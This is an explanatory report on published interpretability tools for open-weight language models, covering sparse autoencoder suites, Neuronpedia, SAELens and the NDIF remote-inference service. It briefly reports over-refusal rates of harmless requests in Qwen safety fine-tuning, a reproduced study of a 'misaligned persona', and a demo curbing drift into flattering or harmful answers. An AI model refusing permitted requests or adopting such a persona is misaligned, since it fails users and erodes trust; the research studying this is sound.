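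The team also used Matryoshka training, which the earlier suite lacked, and penalised latents that are active on a large share of tokens. The 2024 dictionaries had a cluster of such latents, but a strong enough penalty left no latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This helps interpretation a little, since the team's automated scoring rated frequently active latents as slightly less interpretable.

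Each model also comes with crosscoders that cover four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Only the 270M and 1B models have cross-layer transcoders, which need steeply more computing resources as the number of layers grows. The team compared these with ordinary transcoders by tracing how the 1B chat model continues "The National Data Authority (N". The cross-layer transcoders needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the influence on the prediction, and skip connections improved both kinds.

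### Qwen-Scope

Qwen-Scope provides two SAEs for each of the 272 layers in the seven models it covers. All use TopK, with either 50 or 100 active latents per token. In the two MoE models, the narrow SAE has 50 active latents and the wide one has 100, so researchers comparing them cannot separate the effect of width from that of sparsity. The release has no transcoders, so researchers cannot use it to see how an MLP computes what it adds to the residual stream.

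The training runs were much shorter than DeepMind's. Alibaba Cloud says the team sampled 0.5 billion tokens of pretraining data, while Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE.

Qwen's licence is also more restrictive than CC-BY-4.0, which allows almost any use that credits the source. Its model card prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research, or to generate harmful content. Violators lose their authorisation automatically, and the project owner decides what the terms mean. It is unclear how the terms would apply to a study that steers a model into harmful answers to test its safeguards.

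### What the Qwen team did with its dictionaries

The technical report *Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents four kinds of use. The first is steering, for which it gives two examples but no success rates. In one, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese. The team ranked the active latents by strength, found one that responds to Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. In the other, strengthening a latent for classical Chinese made a model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

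The second use is choosing benchmarks. A benchmark is redundant if a small random subset of its questions ranks models in the same order as the full set. Checking this directly requires running many models on the benchmark. The Qwen team instead measured how quickly the set of active latents stops growing as more questions are added, which requires only one model and its SAE. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

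They also compared which latents different benchmarks activate. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents activated by GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's latents. The team concludes that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the overlap in latents correlated at 0.68 with the similarity in models' scores, or 0.76 after adjusting for general ability.

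The third use is working with data. To detect toxic text, the team picked the few latents that were active much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and labelled a text toxic if any of them was active anywhere in it. On English, this reached an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Latents chosen on English examples also worked well for Russian and French, but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Using a tenth of the examples kept about 99% of the performance. The main results do not compare this method with an ordinary probe trained on the same activations, so they do not show that a dictionary works better.

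The team also used latents to decide what safety training data to write. They identified safety-related latents that the existing examples never activated, had a language model write new examples from the latents' descriptions, and kept the ones that activated the intended latent. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures:

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
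|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 targeted | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Alibaba Cloud describes this as a roughly 15-fold improvement in data efficiency, which matches the ratio of 120,000 to 8,000. But compared with 8,000 real examples, the whole gain in accuracy came from refusing fewer harmless requests, and slightly more harmful requests succeeded.

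The fourth use is changing how models train. To stop models slipping into the wrong language, the team added a fine-tuning penalty that discourages the latents for that language. With the larger of two training sets, the share of responses containing unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% for Qwen3-8B.

They treated endless repetition differently, because suppressing the latents involved could damage the model's ability to repeat something when a user asks it to, which activates the same latents. During reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, they steered the model into repeating itself in one answer per group, so that each group had a bad example to penalise. Repetition fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning in all three models they tested. An earlier attempt to steer models towards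 better answers had failed because steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning.

### Running an experiment with a released dictionary

A student can do a first experiment on a single modest GPU. Qwen3-1.7B takes about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a dictionary with 32,768 latents for one of its layers adds less than 0.3 gigabytes. Qwen's model card includes code for the larger 30B model, and the steps are the same for the 1.7B model.

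The student first loads the model and the dictionary file for one layer. For Gemma 3, the open-source library SAELens loads the dictionary from a release name and a label such as "layer_12_width_16k_l0_small". SAELens can also load Qwen-Scope, and Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists the names to use for that model.

The student then attaches a hook, a small function that saves the chosen layer's output each time the layer runs, and gives the model a prompt such as "The capital of France is". The student runs the saved residual stream vector through the encoder and keeps the 50 or 100 highest scores, depending on the dictionary version. The student should ignore the first token of the prompt, because its activations are often extremely large and the Qwen team excluded such outliers from training.

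Most of the latents active at the final token will be unrelated to France. To narrow them down, the student can run a set of prompts about France and a matching set about other countries, then look for the latents whose average activation differs most between the two sets. For a Gemma model, the student can also check on Neuronpedia which texts activate each candidate. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* (2026) lets visitors browse that model's latents but not run their own text through it, but Qwen provides a demonstration program to run locally.

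To test a candidate latent, the student steers the model with that latent's decoder direction. If the latent represents France, adding the direction should make the model mention France in answers where it normally wouldn't, and subtracting it should make such mentions less likely. The student should repeat the test with an unrelated latent at the same strength. The Qwen team ran this kind of check in its work on unwanted Chinese text and found that removing an irrelevant language's direction had a negligible effect.

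For steering, or for finding latents connected to a behaviour, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and medium sparsity, meaning 30 to 60 active latents per token. The model card by McDougall and colleagues also recommends medium sparsity, with either 64,000 or 256,000 latents (256k and 262k are the same size). The medium-sparsity SAEs exist only for four selected depths in each model. The SAEs for every layer have a target of about 10 or about 100 active latents.

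Google DeepMind recommends using the skip-connection transcoders trained on every layer to trace how latents in different layers affect one another. Wider transcoders give a richer picture but can require a great deal of computation, especially on the bigger models, so Google DeepMind suggests researchers may prefer the version with 16,000 latents.

### Research built on the releases

According to McDougall and colleagues, the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, identifying secret knowledge in models, and training safer models. Researchers are now using the second Gemma Scope in similar ways. For example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses it to study how fine-tuning changes a model internally.

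A complete suite lets a small team check a result under many conditions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether the descriptions that language models write for latents still apply when a text changes language, script or wording. The study used a 16,384-latent dictionary at every layer of Gemma 3 27B, then repeated its main analyses on the 1B and 12B models. It also varied the width and sparsity of the dictionaries, and tried Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope, a suite built by outside researchers. The main pattern held throughout. Token position mattered more, since only last-token activations cleanly separated the test conditions from their baselines.

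*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for the 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B models, transcoders for Llama and Qwen models, and some that the team trained itself. It concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", meaning they largely reproduce individual neurons of the MLP they replace. If so, part of what researchers find with a transcoder was already available in the model without extra training. Testing this on four sizes of one model family would have taken much more compute if DeepMind had not published the transcoders.

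### What the releases leave out

DeepMind published the trained dictionaries for both of its suites, but not the activations it had stored to train them. Anyone who wants to train a different kind of dictionary for Gemma has to run the model over billions of tokens again. They also cannot use the same text, because DeepMind sampled it from the distribution of Gemma's pretraining data. The exception is the prompts for the Gemma 3 chat dictionaries, which come from public collections. The text for the Qwen dictionaries is also unavailable, because the Qwen team used its own in-house data.

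The published repositories contain weights, settings and loading examples, but not the training software. DeepMind also released Mishax, a tool it used for much of its interpretability work on Gemma 2, and its papers give the main training settings, including the learning rate and batch size. The Qwen report is less complete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well 44 released SAEs reconstruct activations, including SAEs from both Gemma Scope releases, and then examined six from Qwen-Scope. Qwen had removed activations above a certain size before training but did not state the cutoff, so the paper tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median.

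None of the three releases covers a closed model. They also go out of date quickly. Google announced the next generation of Gemma in *Gemma 4* (2026), less than four months after Gemma Scope 2 came out, and the Gemma 3 dictionaries do not fit the new models.

Outside researchers have begun to fill some of the gaps. Most of Qwen-Scope covers base models, although people mostly use the chat versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3, trained using FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text. These SAEs cover the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream.

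## What have researchers outside the developers built for themselves?

A university team, individual volunteers, a small grant-funded organisation and several companies have published dictionaries for open-weight models that they did not develop. Most cover only one or a few layers of a model. Llama Scope was an early exception. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released it in October 2024 for Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had published that July.

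### Llama Scope

In *Llama Scope* (2024), He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 dictionaries on the base version of the model. Each of its 32 layers has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders that imitate the MLP. Each type comes in two sizes, 32,768 and 131,072 latents, for about 21 million latents across all layers. The training text came from SlimPajama, a public dataset, so outsiders can train new dictionaries on similar text, which is not possible for Gemma Scope or Qwen-Scope.

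The team changed the TopK method in three ways. Ordinary TopK fixes every decoder direction at length 1 and keeps the latents with the highest activations. He and colleagues let the lengths vary during training and ranked latents by activation multiplied by length, which measures how much each latent adds to the reconstruction. For example, a latent with activation 2 and a direction of length 3 outranks one with activation 4 and a direction of length 1. In their comparison, ordinary TopK explained at least 5 percentage points less of the variance, but they suspect a bug in their implementation of it, so this is weak evidence that the change helps.

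The second change was to start training with 4,096 active latents per token and reduce the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. When the team fixed it at 50 from the start, latents began to activate only about a third of the way through. Both runs ended with the same reconstruction error, so the gradual reduction mainly saves training time.

After training, the team replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU, set so that 50 latents are active on average. A latent then no longer switches off just because others are more strongly active. Reconstruction quality barely changed.

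The new dictionaries used about 50 active latents, down from about 150 in the older ReLU dictionaries, and reconstructed activations at least as well. They were not noticeably easier to understand. GPT-4o rated 768 latents of both kinds by how clear the pattern was in the 20 texts that most activated each one, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two. The team checked some of the latents by hand and found no recognisable pattern in about 10% of them.

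He and colleagues also tested the dictionaries on text longer than their training data. They had cut every training document to 1,024 tokens, and they tested the layer 15 dictionaries on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55.

The team tested the residual stream dictionaries on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B by splicing them in one at a time on 4,000 real conversations. Only the dictionaries for the final layer did significantly worse than on the base model. With the wider dictionary at layer 15, next-token prediction loss rose by 0.162 on the base model and by only 0.090 on the chat model. Chat tasks may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors, so the team does not conclude that the dictionary fits the chat model better. The test also cannot show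 whether the dictionary misses concepts that the model learned during chat training.

One Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train a dictionary for a model of this size with the team's code, which generates activations during training. Storing the activations first would require about 2 terabytes of disk space and a reading speed of at least 500 megabytes per second.

### OpenMOSS's work since 2024

The page for OpenMOSS's training library, *Llamascopium*, lists several later projects. In August 2025, the team traced many of the latents that never activate to the fact that attention outputs lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace of the activation space, and proposed starting training with directions inside that subspace. A month later, it used crosscoders to follow how concepts develop across a model's training checkpoints.

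Llama Scope 2, the successor to the 2024 suite, came out in April 2026. Despite its name, it covers Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B (Neuronpedia, *Qwen3-1.7B*). It combines transcoders with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces the attention heads in a layer with thousands of small attention units, only a few of which are active at a time.

Unlike transcoders alone, Lorsa lets a researcher see which latents at two tokens contributed most to the match between one token's query and the other's key. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, this shows why a unit attends from one token to another. So far the suite covers only one model, about a fifth the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

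### Other outside suites

Goodfire released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the chat versions of two Llama models in January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one SAE for layer 19 of the 8B model, which has 32 layers, and one for layer 50 of the 70B model, which has 80. On average, 91 latents are active per token in the first SAE and 121 in the second. To test steering, Goodfire tried to make the models behave in particular ways, such as talking like a pirate or sounding melancholy, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the answers from 0 to 10, but the announcement doesn't include the scores.

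Andy Arditi, who released his SAEs independently from a personal account, covered more layers. His SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* dates to September 2025, have about 131,000 latents each and use BatchTopK. Neuronpedia hosts them for at least five of the model's 24 layers, spread between layers 3 and 23. He and a colleague named Chen also trained SAEs on seven layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to reproduce a study of a "misaligned persona" inside language models.

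David Chanin's SAEs cover many models but few layers of each. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) listed 14 newly available SAEs in June 2026, each for one layer near the middle of a model. Three of the 14 come from Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. The others include three for Google's Gemma 4 models, at layer 30 of the 31B model, layer 17 of E2B and layer 21 of E4B, and two for Olmo 3. Olmo 3's developer also publishes its training data, so a researcher could look there for the documents that gave rise to a latent.

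Some volunteers have covered every layer of a model by themselves. In 2026 one volunteer, rhizomatous, released *gemma-loupe*, which has SAEs for all 35 text layers of Gemma 4 E2B, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a larger model, but its maker trained each SAE only on code, about 110 million tokens, and built the suite mainly to help train a draft model, a small network that guesses a larger model's next tokens. *Olmo 3 7B Think SAEs* covers four layers and used about 20 million activations for each, while Gemma Scope used at least 200 times as many.

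| Suite | Made by | Models | Layers | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | University team | Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders |
| Llama Scope 2 | University team | Qwen3-1.7B | All | Transcoders, sparse attention |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | Company | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One each | Residual stream |
| Arditi's gpt-oss SAEs | Individual | gpt-oss-20b | At least 5 of 24 | Residual stream |
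| Chanin's Gemma 4 SAEs | Grant-funded organisation | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B, 31B | One each | Residual stream |
| gemma-loupe | Individual | Gemma 4 E2B | All 35 | Residual stream |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Developer | Gemma 3, five sizes | All | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoders, crosscoders |
| Qwen-Scope | Developer | Seven Qwen models | All | Residual stream |

A dictionary for a single layer is enough to look for a concept and steer the model with it. Finding the layer where the concept first appears, or how the model computes it from earlier layers, requires dictionaries for every layer, preferably transcoders. The developers' suites therefore support more kinds of experiment on large models, although Llama Scope covers more sites than Qwen-Scope. Hansen also announced cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3 from the company BluelightAI, which work with circuit-tracer, an open-source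 library for tracing how latents affect one another.

### SAELens

Dictionaries from different makers have different file formats and activation functions, but SAELens loads many of them with the same few lines of code. A file in its repository lists the supported releases, and the instructions in Google's model cards for Gemma Scope 2 use SAELens.

The library also trains new dictionaries. A researcher chooses the model, the site, the number of latents and the type of SAE, including the JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs. Fudan's team says an early version of SAELens inspired the design of its own library.

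SAELens is also useful for testing training methods. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe an addition to SAELens called SynthSAEBench, which provides artificial data made from 16,000 known directions and designed to imitate real activations. They have used it to compare five types of SAE. A method that fails on this data is unlikely to be reliable on a real model, but one that succeeds may still be unreliable, because real activations may have structure that the artificial data lacks.

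### Neuronpedia

On Neuronpedia, people can study a model's latents without a GPU. Each latent has a page with the texts that activate it most and usually an explanation written by a language model. For the models Neuronpedia runs on its own servers, visitors can enter a sentence to see which latents it activates, or steer the model with a latent and read the result. They can also do this from their own code through an API. In June 2026, Neuronpedia was running more than 20 models.

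Neuronpedia began in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site first asked the public to explain neurons through an online game with leaderboards and collectibles. Players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The team closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question, and then concentrated on tools for researchers.

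Since January 2026, the site has also hosted a demonstration that Anthropic helped develop, in which visitors chat with two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One runs normally. In the other, the software limits how far the model's activations can drift from the direction associated with its usual assistant character. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, say that the limited version resists drifting into harmful or flattering answers, though not perfectly.

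Neuronpedia restricts visitors to the operations it offers, and its hosting has other limits. When it added Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE in November 2025, it accepted at most four prompts per request, of up to 256 tokens each. This was the largest model it had supported, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. For some newer dictionaries, visitors can browse the latents but not run text through the model. Those who need to run text with Chanin's Gemma 4 31B dictionary can ask the team, according to its page in *Gemma 4 SAEs*.

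### interp-engine

The software that runs models for Neuronpedia has been available separately since August 2026. Researchers often run open-weight models with Transformers, a Hugging Face library that makes internal activations easy to reach but is slow for large models. Inference servers such as vLLM are much faster, partly because they process tokens from many requests at once. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes another tool of this kind, explains that this makes interpretability work harder because the software has to apply each edit only to the request it was meant for.

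*Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, which uses vLLM by default and can read and change activations at 34 places inside a model, whereas standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. These places have the same names in every model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so researchers can repeat an experiment on another model without working out how its code labels each part. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model, interp-engine had over 40 times the throughput of Transformers. In a separate test on the same model, using an Anthropic method for examining activations, it produced the same output about seven times as fast.

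Lin's team checked the engine's results for more than 50 models against Transformers and other interpretability tools, and found and helped fix errors in some of those tools. The engine also includes a calculator that recommends a GPU for a given model and set of access points, which helps a university group decide whether it can afford an experiment.

### Who pays, and how quickly new dictionaries appear

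The teams behind SAELens and Neuronpedia both belong to Decode Research. Neuronpedia's acknowledgements list several philanthropic funders, including the Long Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, as well as OpenAI's former Superalignment team. Decode also takes donations. The cloud provider Modal supplied the computing power for two of Chanin's SAEs. Other outside work depends on a similar mix of philanthropic and company support. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* was funded by a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy and used computing resources from the cloud company CoreWeave.

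Even producing a latent's page costs money, because one model has to process a large body of text to find the examples and another has to write the explanation. Decode applied for a separate grant to cover this. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of Gemma Scope, offered to pay at least part of it on the Manifund page *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. The funding for outside tools therefore isn't entirely separate from the companies that develop the models.

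Goodfire has investors instead of donors, and *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among them. Goodfire also used its Llama SAEs in Ember, a product it sold. After the two Llama models, it published SAEs for one layer of DeepSeek-R1 and, in August 2025, one layer of gpt-oss-20b. Its Hugging Face page lists no later dictionary for a language model, although the company has since worked on the much larger Kimi K2 Thinking. A company has little reason to keep publishing dictionaries once its business no longer depends on them.

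Outside researchers can publish SAEs quickly when they cover only a few layers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in early August 2025, and Goodfire published its SAE for one layer by 8 August. Arditi's followed in September, and Neuronpedia announced hosted access to the model in November. Covering every layer and site takes longer. Llama Scope came out about three months after its model, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 came out about nine months after Gemma 3.

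### Checking quality and keeping the tools running

Nobody checks a dictionary before its maker publishes it. The Llama Scope paper reports reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability measurements, but volunteers often publish far fewer measurements. The page for gemma-loupe, for example, has detailed training settings and a warning that the SAEs may work less well outside English, but no reconstruction scores. The maker of the Qwen3.8 suite says that an earlier version, trained on less code, does better on the model's reasoning text.

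The explanations need checking too. Neuronpedia's explanations for two of Arditi's latents, one in layer 11 and one in layer 23, are "and" and "O", and neither has a score. Neuronpedia also rewrites explanations as better language models become available, as it did for many Gemma Scope latents in 2025. Researchers who choose latents by their explanations should therefore record each latent's number and the explanation they saw.

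SAEBench is a benchmark that compares SAEs on shared tests. Its authors, listed in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, include Chanin, Neuronpedia's Johnny Lin and several researchers who worked on Gemma Scope. They know the subject well, but they are testing the kind of tool they build.

The outside tools rely on very few people. Decode lost an important researcher when Curt Tigges left, and a funder on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects* was relieved that Chanin was willing to step in. Goodfire's Hugging Face page now lists Tigges as a member.

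If the maker of a dictionary stops work, researchers can still use the copies they have downloaded. Other people could run their own copy of Neuronpedia, because Lin published its code in March 2025. The release included more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models and over 60 million latents, neurons and other concepts. Lin named poor documentation as the biggest risk to this plan and expected the existing team to keep doing most of the work. Hosted access would be harder to replace, since someone would have to keep paying for the GPUs.

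## How does a remote service let researchers work inside models they cannot run?

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service developed at Northeastern University, is less restrictive than Neuronpedia because researchers can run their own experiments inside the models it hosts. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop, and a server runs it inside a model already in GPU memory and returns only the results the researcher chose to keep.

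The hosted models are all open-weight, but few academics have the hardware to run the largest. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024), presented at ICLR 2025, surveys the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. The median publicly released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times the size by 2024. Hardware probably explains part of this gap, but small models are also the sensible choice for many questions, and the survey cannot separate the two reasons.

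### Writing an experiment on a laptop

NNsight, an open-source library from the same team, lets researchers read and edit activations using PyTorch, the standard Python software for neural networks. The code below runs a version of the Colosseum and Louvre patching experiment on a model with 70 billion parameters.

```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

CONFIG.set_default_api_key("YOUR_NDIF_KEY")
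model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")

prompts = ["The Colosseum is located in the city of",
           "The Louvre is located in the city of"]

with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    layer = model.model.layers[60]
    layer.output[1, -1] = layer.output[0, -1]
    answer = model.output.logits[1, -1].argmax(-1).save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(answer))
```

The first line imports the parts of the library that the experiment needs, and the second stores the researcher's NDIF key. When the code creates `model`, NNsight downloads only the model's configuration and tokenizer, and builds a skeleton that has the right layers and array sizes but no weights. `prompts` holds the two sentences.

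The `with` line opens a block that describes one run of the model on both prompts. Setting `remote=True` sends that run to NDIF. Without it, NNsight would load the weights on the researcher's own machine and run the same block there.

Inside the block, `layer` is layer 60 of 80, counting from 0. The next line makes the patch by overwriting the Louvre prompt's residual stream at its final token with the Colosseum prompt's. In the square brackets, the first number picks the prompt (0 for the Colosseum, 1 for the Louvre) and −1 picks the final token. The `answer` line finds the model's highest-scoring next token after the Louvre prompt and marks it with `.save()`. The server discards anything not marked this way.

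The last line converts the saved token number into text. If it prints "Rome" instead of "Paris", the patched vector carried the information that determines the answer at that layer. The server sends back only the token number, although running the model on the two prompts took billions of calculations.

### From code to intervention graph

The server needs a record of the experiment that it can fit into the model's own computation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this record an intervention graph. They treat a model as a graph whose nodes are values ($V$) and operations on those values ($A$). The researcher's code adds values $V'$ and operations $A'$ of its own, and two sets of links join the two graphs:

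$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

A link in $\mathcal{G}$, called a getter, passes a value from the model to the researcher's code. A link in $\mathcal{S}$, called a setter, passes a value from the researcher's code back to the model. In the example, getters read the output of layer 60 and the final scores, and a setter puts the patched output back where layer 61 will read it.

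The combined graph cannot contain a loop. For instance, an edit at layer 5 cannot use the output of layer 10 from the same run, because the model computes layer 10 after layer 5. The researcher has to run the model once to get the layer 10 output and again to make the edit. NNsight can group several runs into a session and send them to the server as one request, so the intermediate values can stay on the server.

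As the paper describes it, NNsight builds the graph as Python reads the block, and the model does not run until the block ends. NNsight then converts the graph to JSON, a standard text format, and sends it to NDIF, which adds it to a queue for the requested model. When the graph's turn comes, the server starts the model and, at each layer the graph refers to, carries out the researcher's operations before continuing. It then stores the saved values and notifies the laptop, which downloads them.

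The library has since switched to extracting the block, compiling it, and running it as ordinary Python in a separate thread, according to NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide written for AI coding assistants. When the code needs a value that the model has not yet computed, the thread waits. Researchers can therefore write an ordinary `if` statement that depends on an activation, but they must access layers in the order the model runs them. Code that accesses layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already finished.

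### Sharing one model among many users

Anthropic's internal system for similar work, Garçon, runs any code a researcher submits. This makes it unsafe for users to share a model, so each one needs a separate copy. Giving every user a copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would defeat the purpose of a public service.

NDIF keeps one copy of a model in memory and runs requests from different people on it in turn. Edits apply only to the run that contains them. In the patching example, the server changes the activation for the Louvre prompt during one run, and the next user's request starts from the unmodified model. Users can access only a copy of the stored parameters, so one person's mistaken weight edit does not affect anyone else's results. Remote code can use only certain Python modules, which are listed in the NNsight technical guide.

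Some developers require users to accept a licence before downloading their models. NDIF enforces this through Hugging Face, where a user has to download the model's skeleton to build a request. Hugging Face refuses the download if the developer has not approved that user.

Because requests take turns, ten people who each submit a short prompt need ten separate runs, even though a GPU could process the prompts together. The 2024 paper describes a plan to combine requests into one batch, in which each user's code can access only its own rows.

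### Splitting a model across GPUs

A model of 405 billion parameters does not fit on one GPU, so NDIF gives each GPU a slice of the model's matrices, which splits the activations too. If an activation of eight numbers were split across two GPUs, the first might hold numbers 1 to 4 and the second numbers 5 to 8. A researcher who wanted to set the sixth number to zero would have to find out which GPU held it and write code for that GPU.

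With NDIF, researchers don't have to assemble the slices of a split model themselves. Every GPU receives the full intervention graph. When the model reaches a value that the graph reads or edits, the GPUs exchange their slices and assemble the complete activation. The researcher's operations run on that activation, and NDIF then divides the result among the GPUs as before. Only one GPU communicates with the user. Edits written for a small model on a laptop can therefore run on a split model with only layer numbers and names changed.

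### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first checked whether NNsight is slower than three other libraries for reading and editing activations (baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens) when all four run on the researcher's own GPUs. With Llama-3.1-8B, each library took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds to run activation patching on 32 sentences that require the model to work out who receives something. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model, probably because it converts the weights to a standard format, while the others took 4.5 to 6 seconds.

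They then compared running an experiment with NNsight on a machine with four H100 GPUs to sending the same experiment to an NDIF server with the same hardware. The table shows average times in seconds for some of the models they tested. OPT is an older family of open-weight models from Meta.

| Model | Own machine: loading | Own machine: patching | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
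| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

Setup on NDIF takes under a second at every model size because the model is already in memory. Patching is slower on NDIF for every model in the table because the request and results have to cross the network. The paper reports that NDIF is faster from about 3 billion parameters upward, but this is true only if loading time is included. With Llama-3.1-70B, a researcher who has a machine with four H100s can load the model once and save about 0.4 seconds on each later batch, so running locally becomes faster overall after about 114 batches.

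The paper also compared NDIF with Petals, in which volunteers' computers each run a few layers of a large model. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster at patching. A Petals user has to download the activation, edit it locally and upload it again, while NDIF makes the edit on the server.

The last test simulated between 1 and 100 people using Llama-3.1-8B at the same time on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Each request contained a prompt of up to 24 tokens and saved the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, as expected from a queue, and became less predictable. These requests were very small, so the test doesn't show how long a short request would wait behind someone else's hour-long training job.

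### The service in 2026

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF through a $9 million grant to Northeastern. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems* lists a four-year grant starting in May 2024, so the current funding ends in 2028. NDIF runs on Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

NDIF uses a small part of that cluster: one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. In June 2026 that page listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". "Hot" models appear to be ready to use, while NDIF has to move "warm" ones onto the GPUs first. Such a distinction is necessary because the H200 machine has about 1,100 gigabytes of GPU memory, and the two largest models together need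 nearly 1,500, even if DeepSeek-R1 takes only one byte per parameter.

Researchers can also request models not on the front page. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertises on-demand loading of models, including checkpoints, and shows OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell among its examples. With checkpoints loaded this way, researchers don't have to download a full copy of the weights for every stage of training.

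People who do not write code can run experiments on NDIF's models through a website called Workbench. NDIF opened it as a public beta in October 2025, advertising it for its access to models the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama (NDIF, 2025). NDIF also runs training workshops with PIT-UN, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges.

Anyone in the world can install NNsight and use it on their own hardware. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the grant-funded GPUs are for education and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. These users register through CILogon, a login service that accepts university accounts, and receive a free key.

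NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that use NDIF or NNsight. This count is a poor measure of research on very large models because it includes papers whose researchers ran NNsight on small models of their own.

### eDIF, a European pilot

The code for the NDIF server is public, so other institutions can set up their own. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes one set up at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany with help from the NDIF team. The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025 on a server with eight 48-gigabyte A6000 GPUs. The 16 researchers chosen from 29 applicants came from seven European countries.

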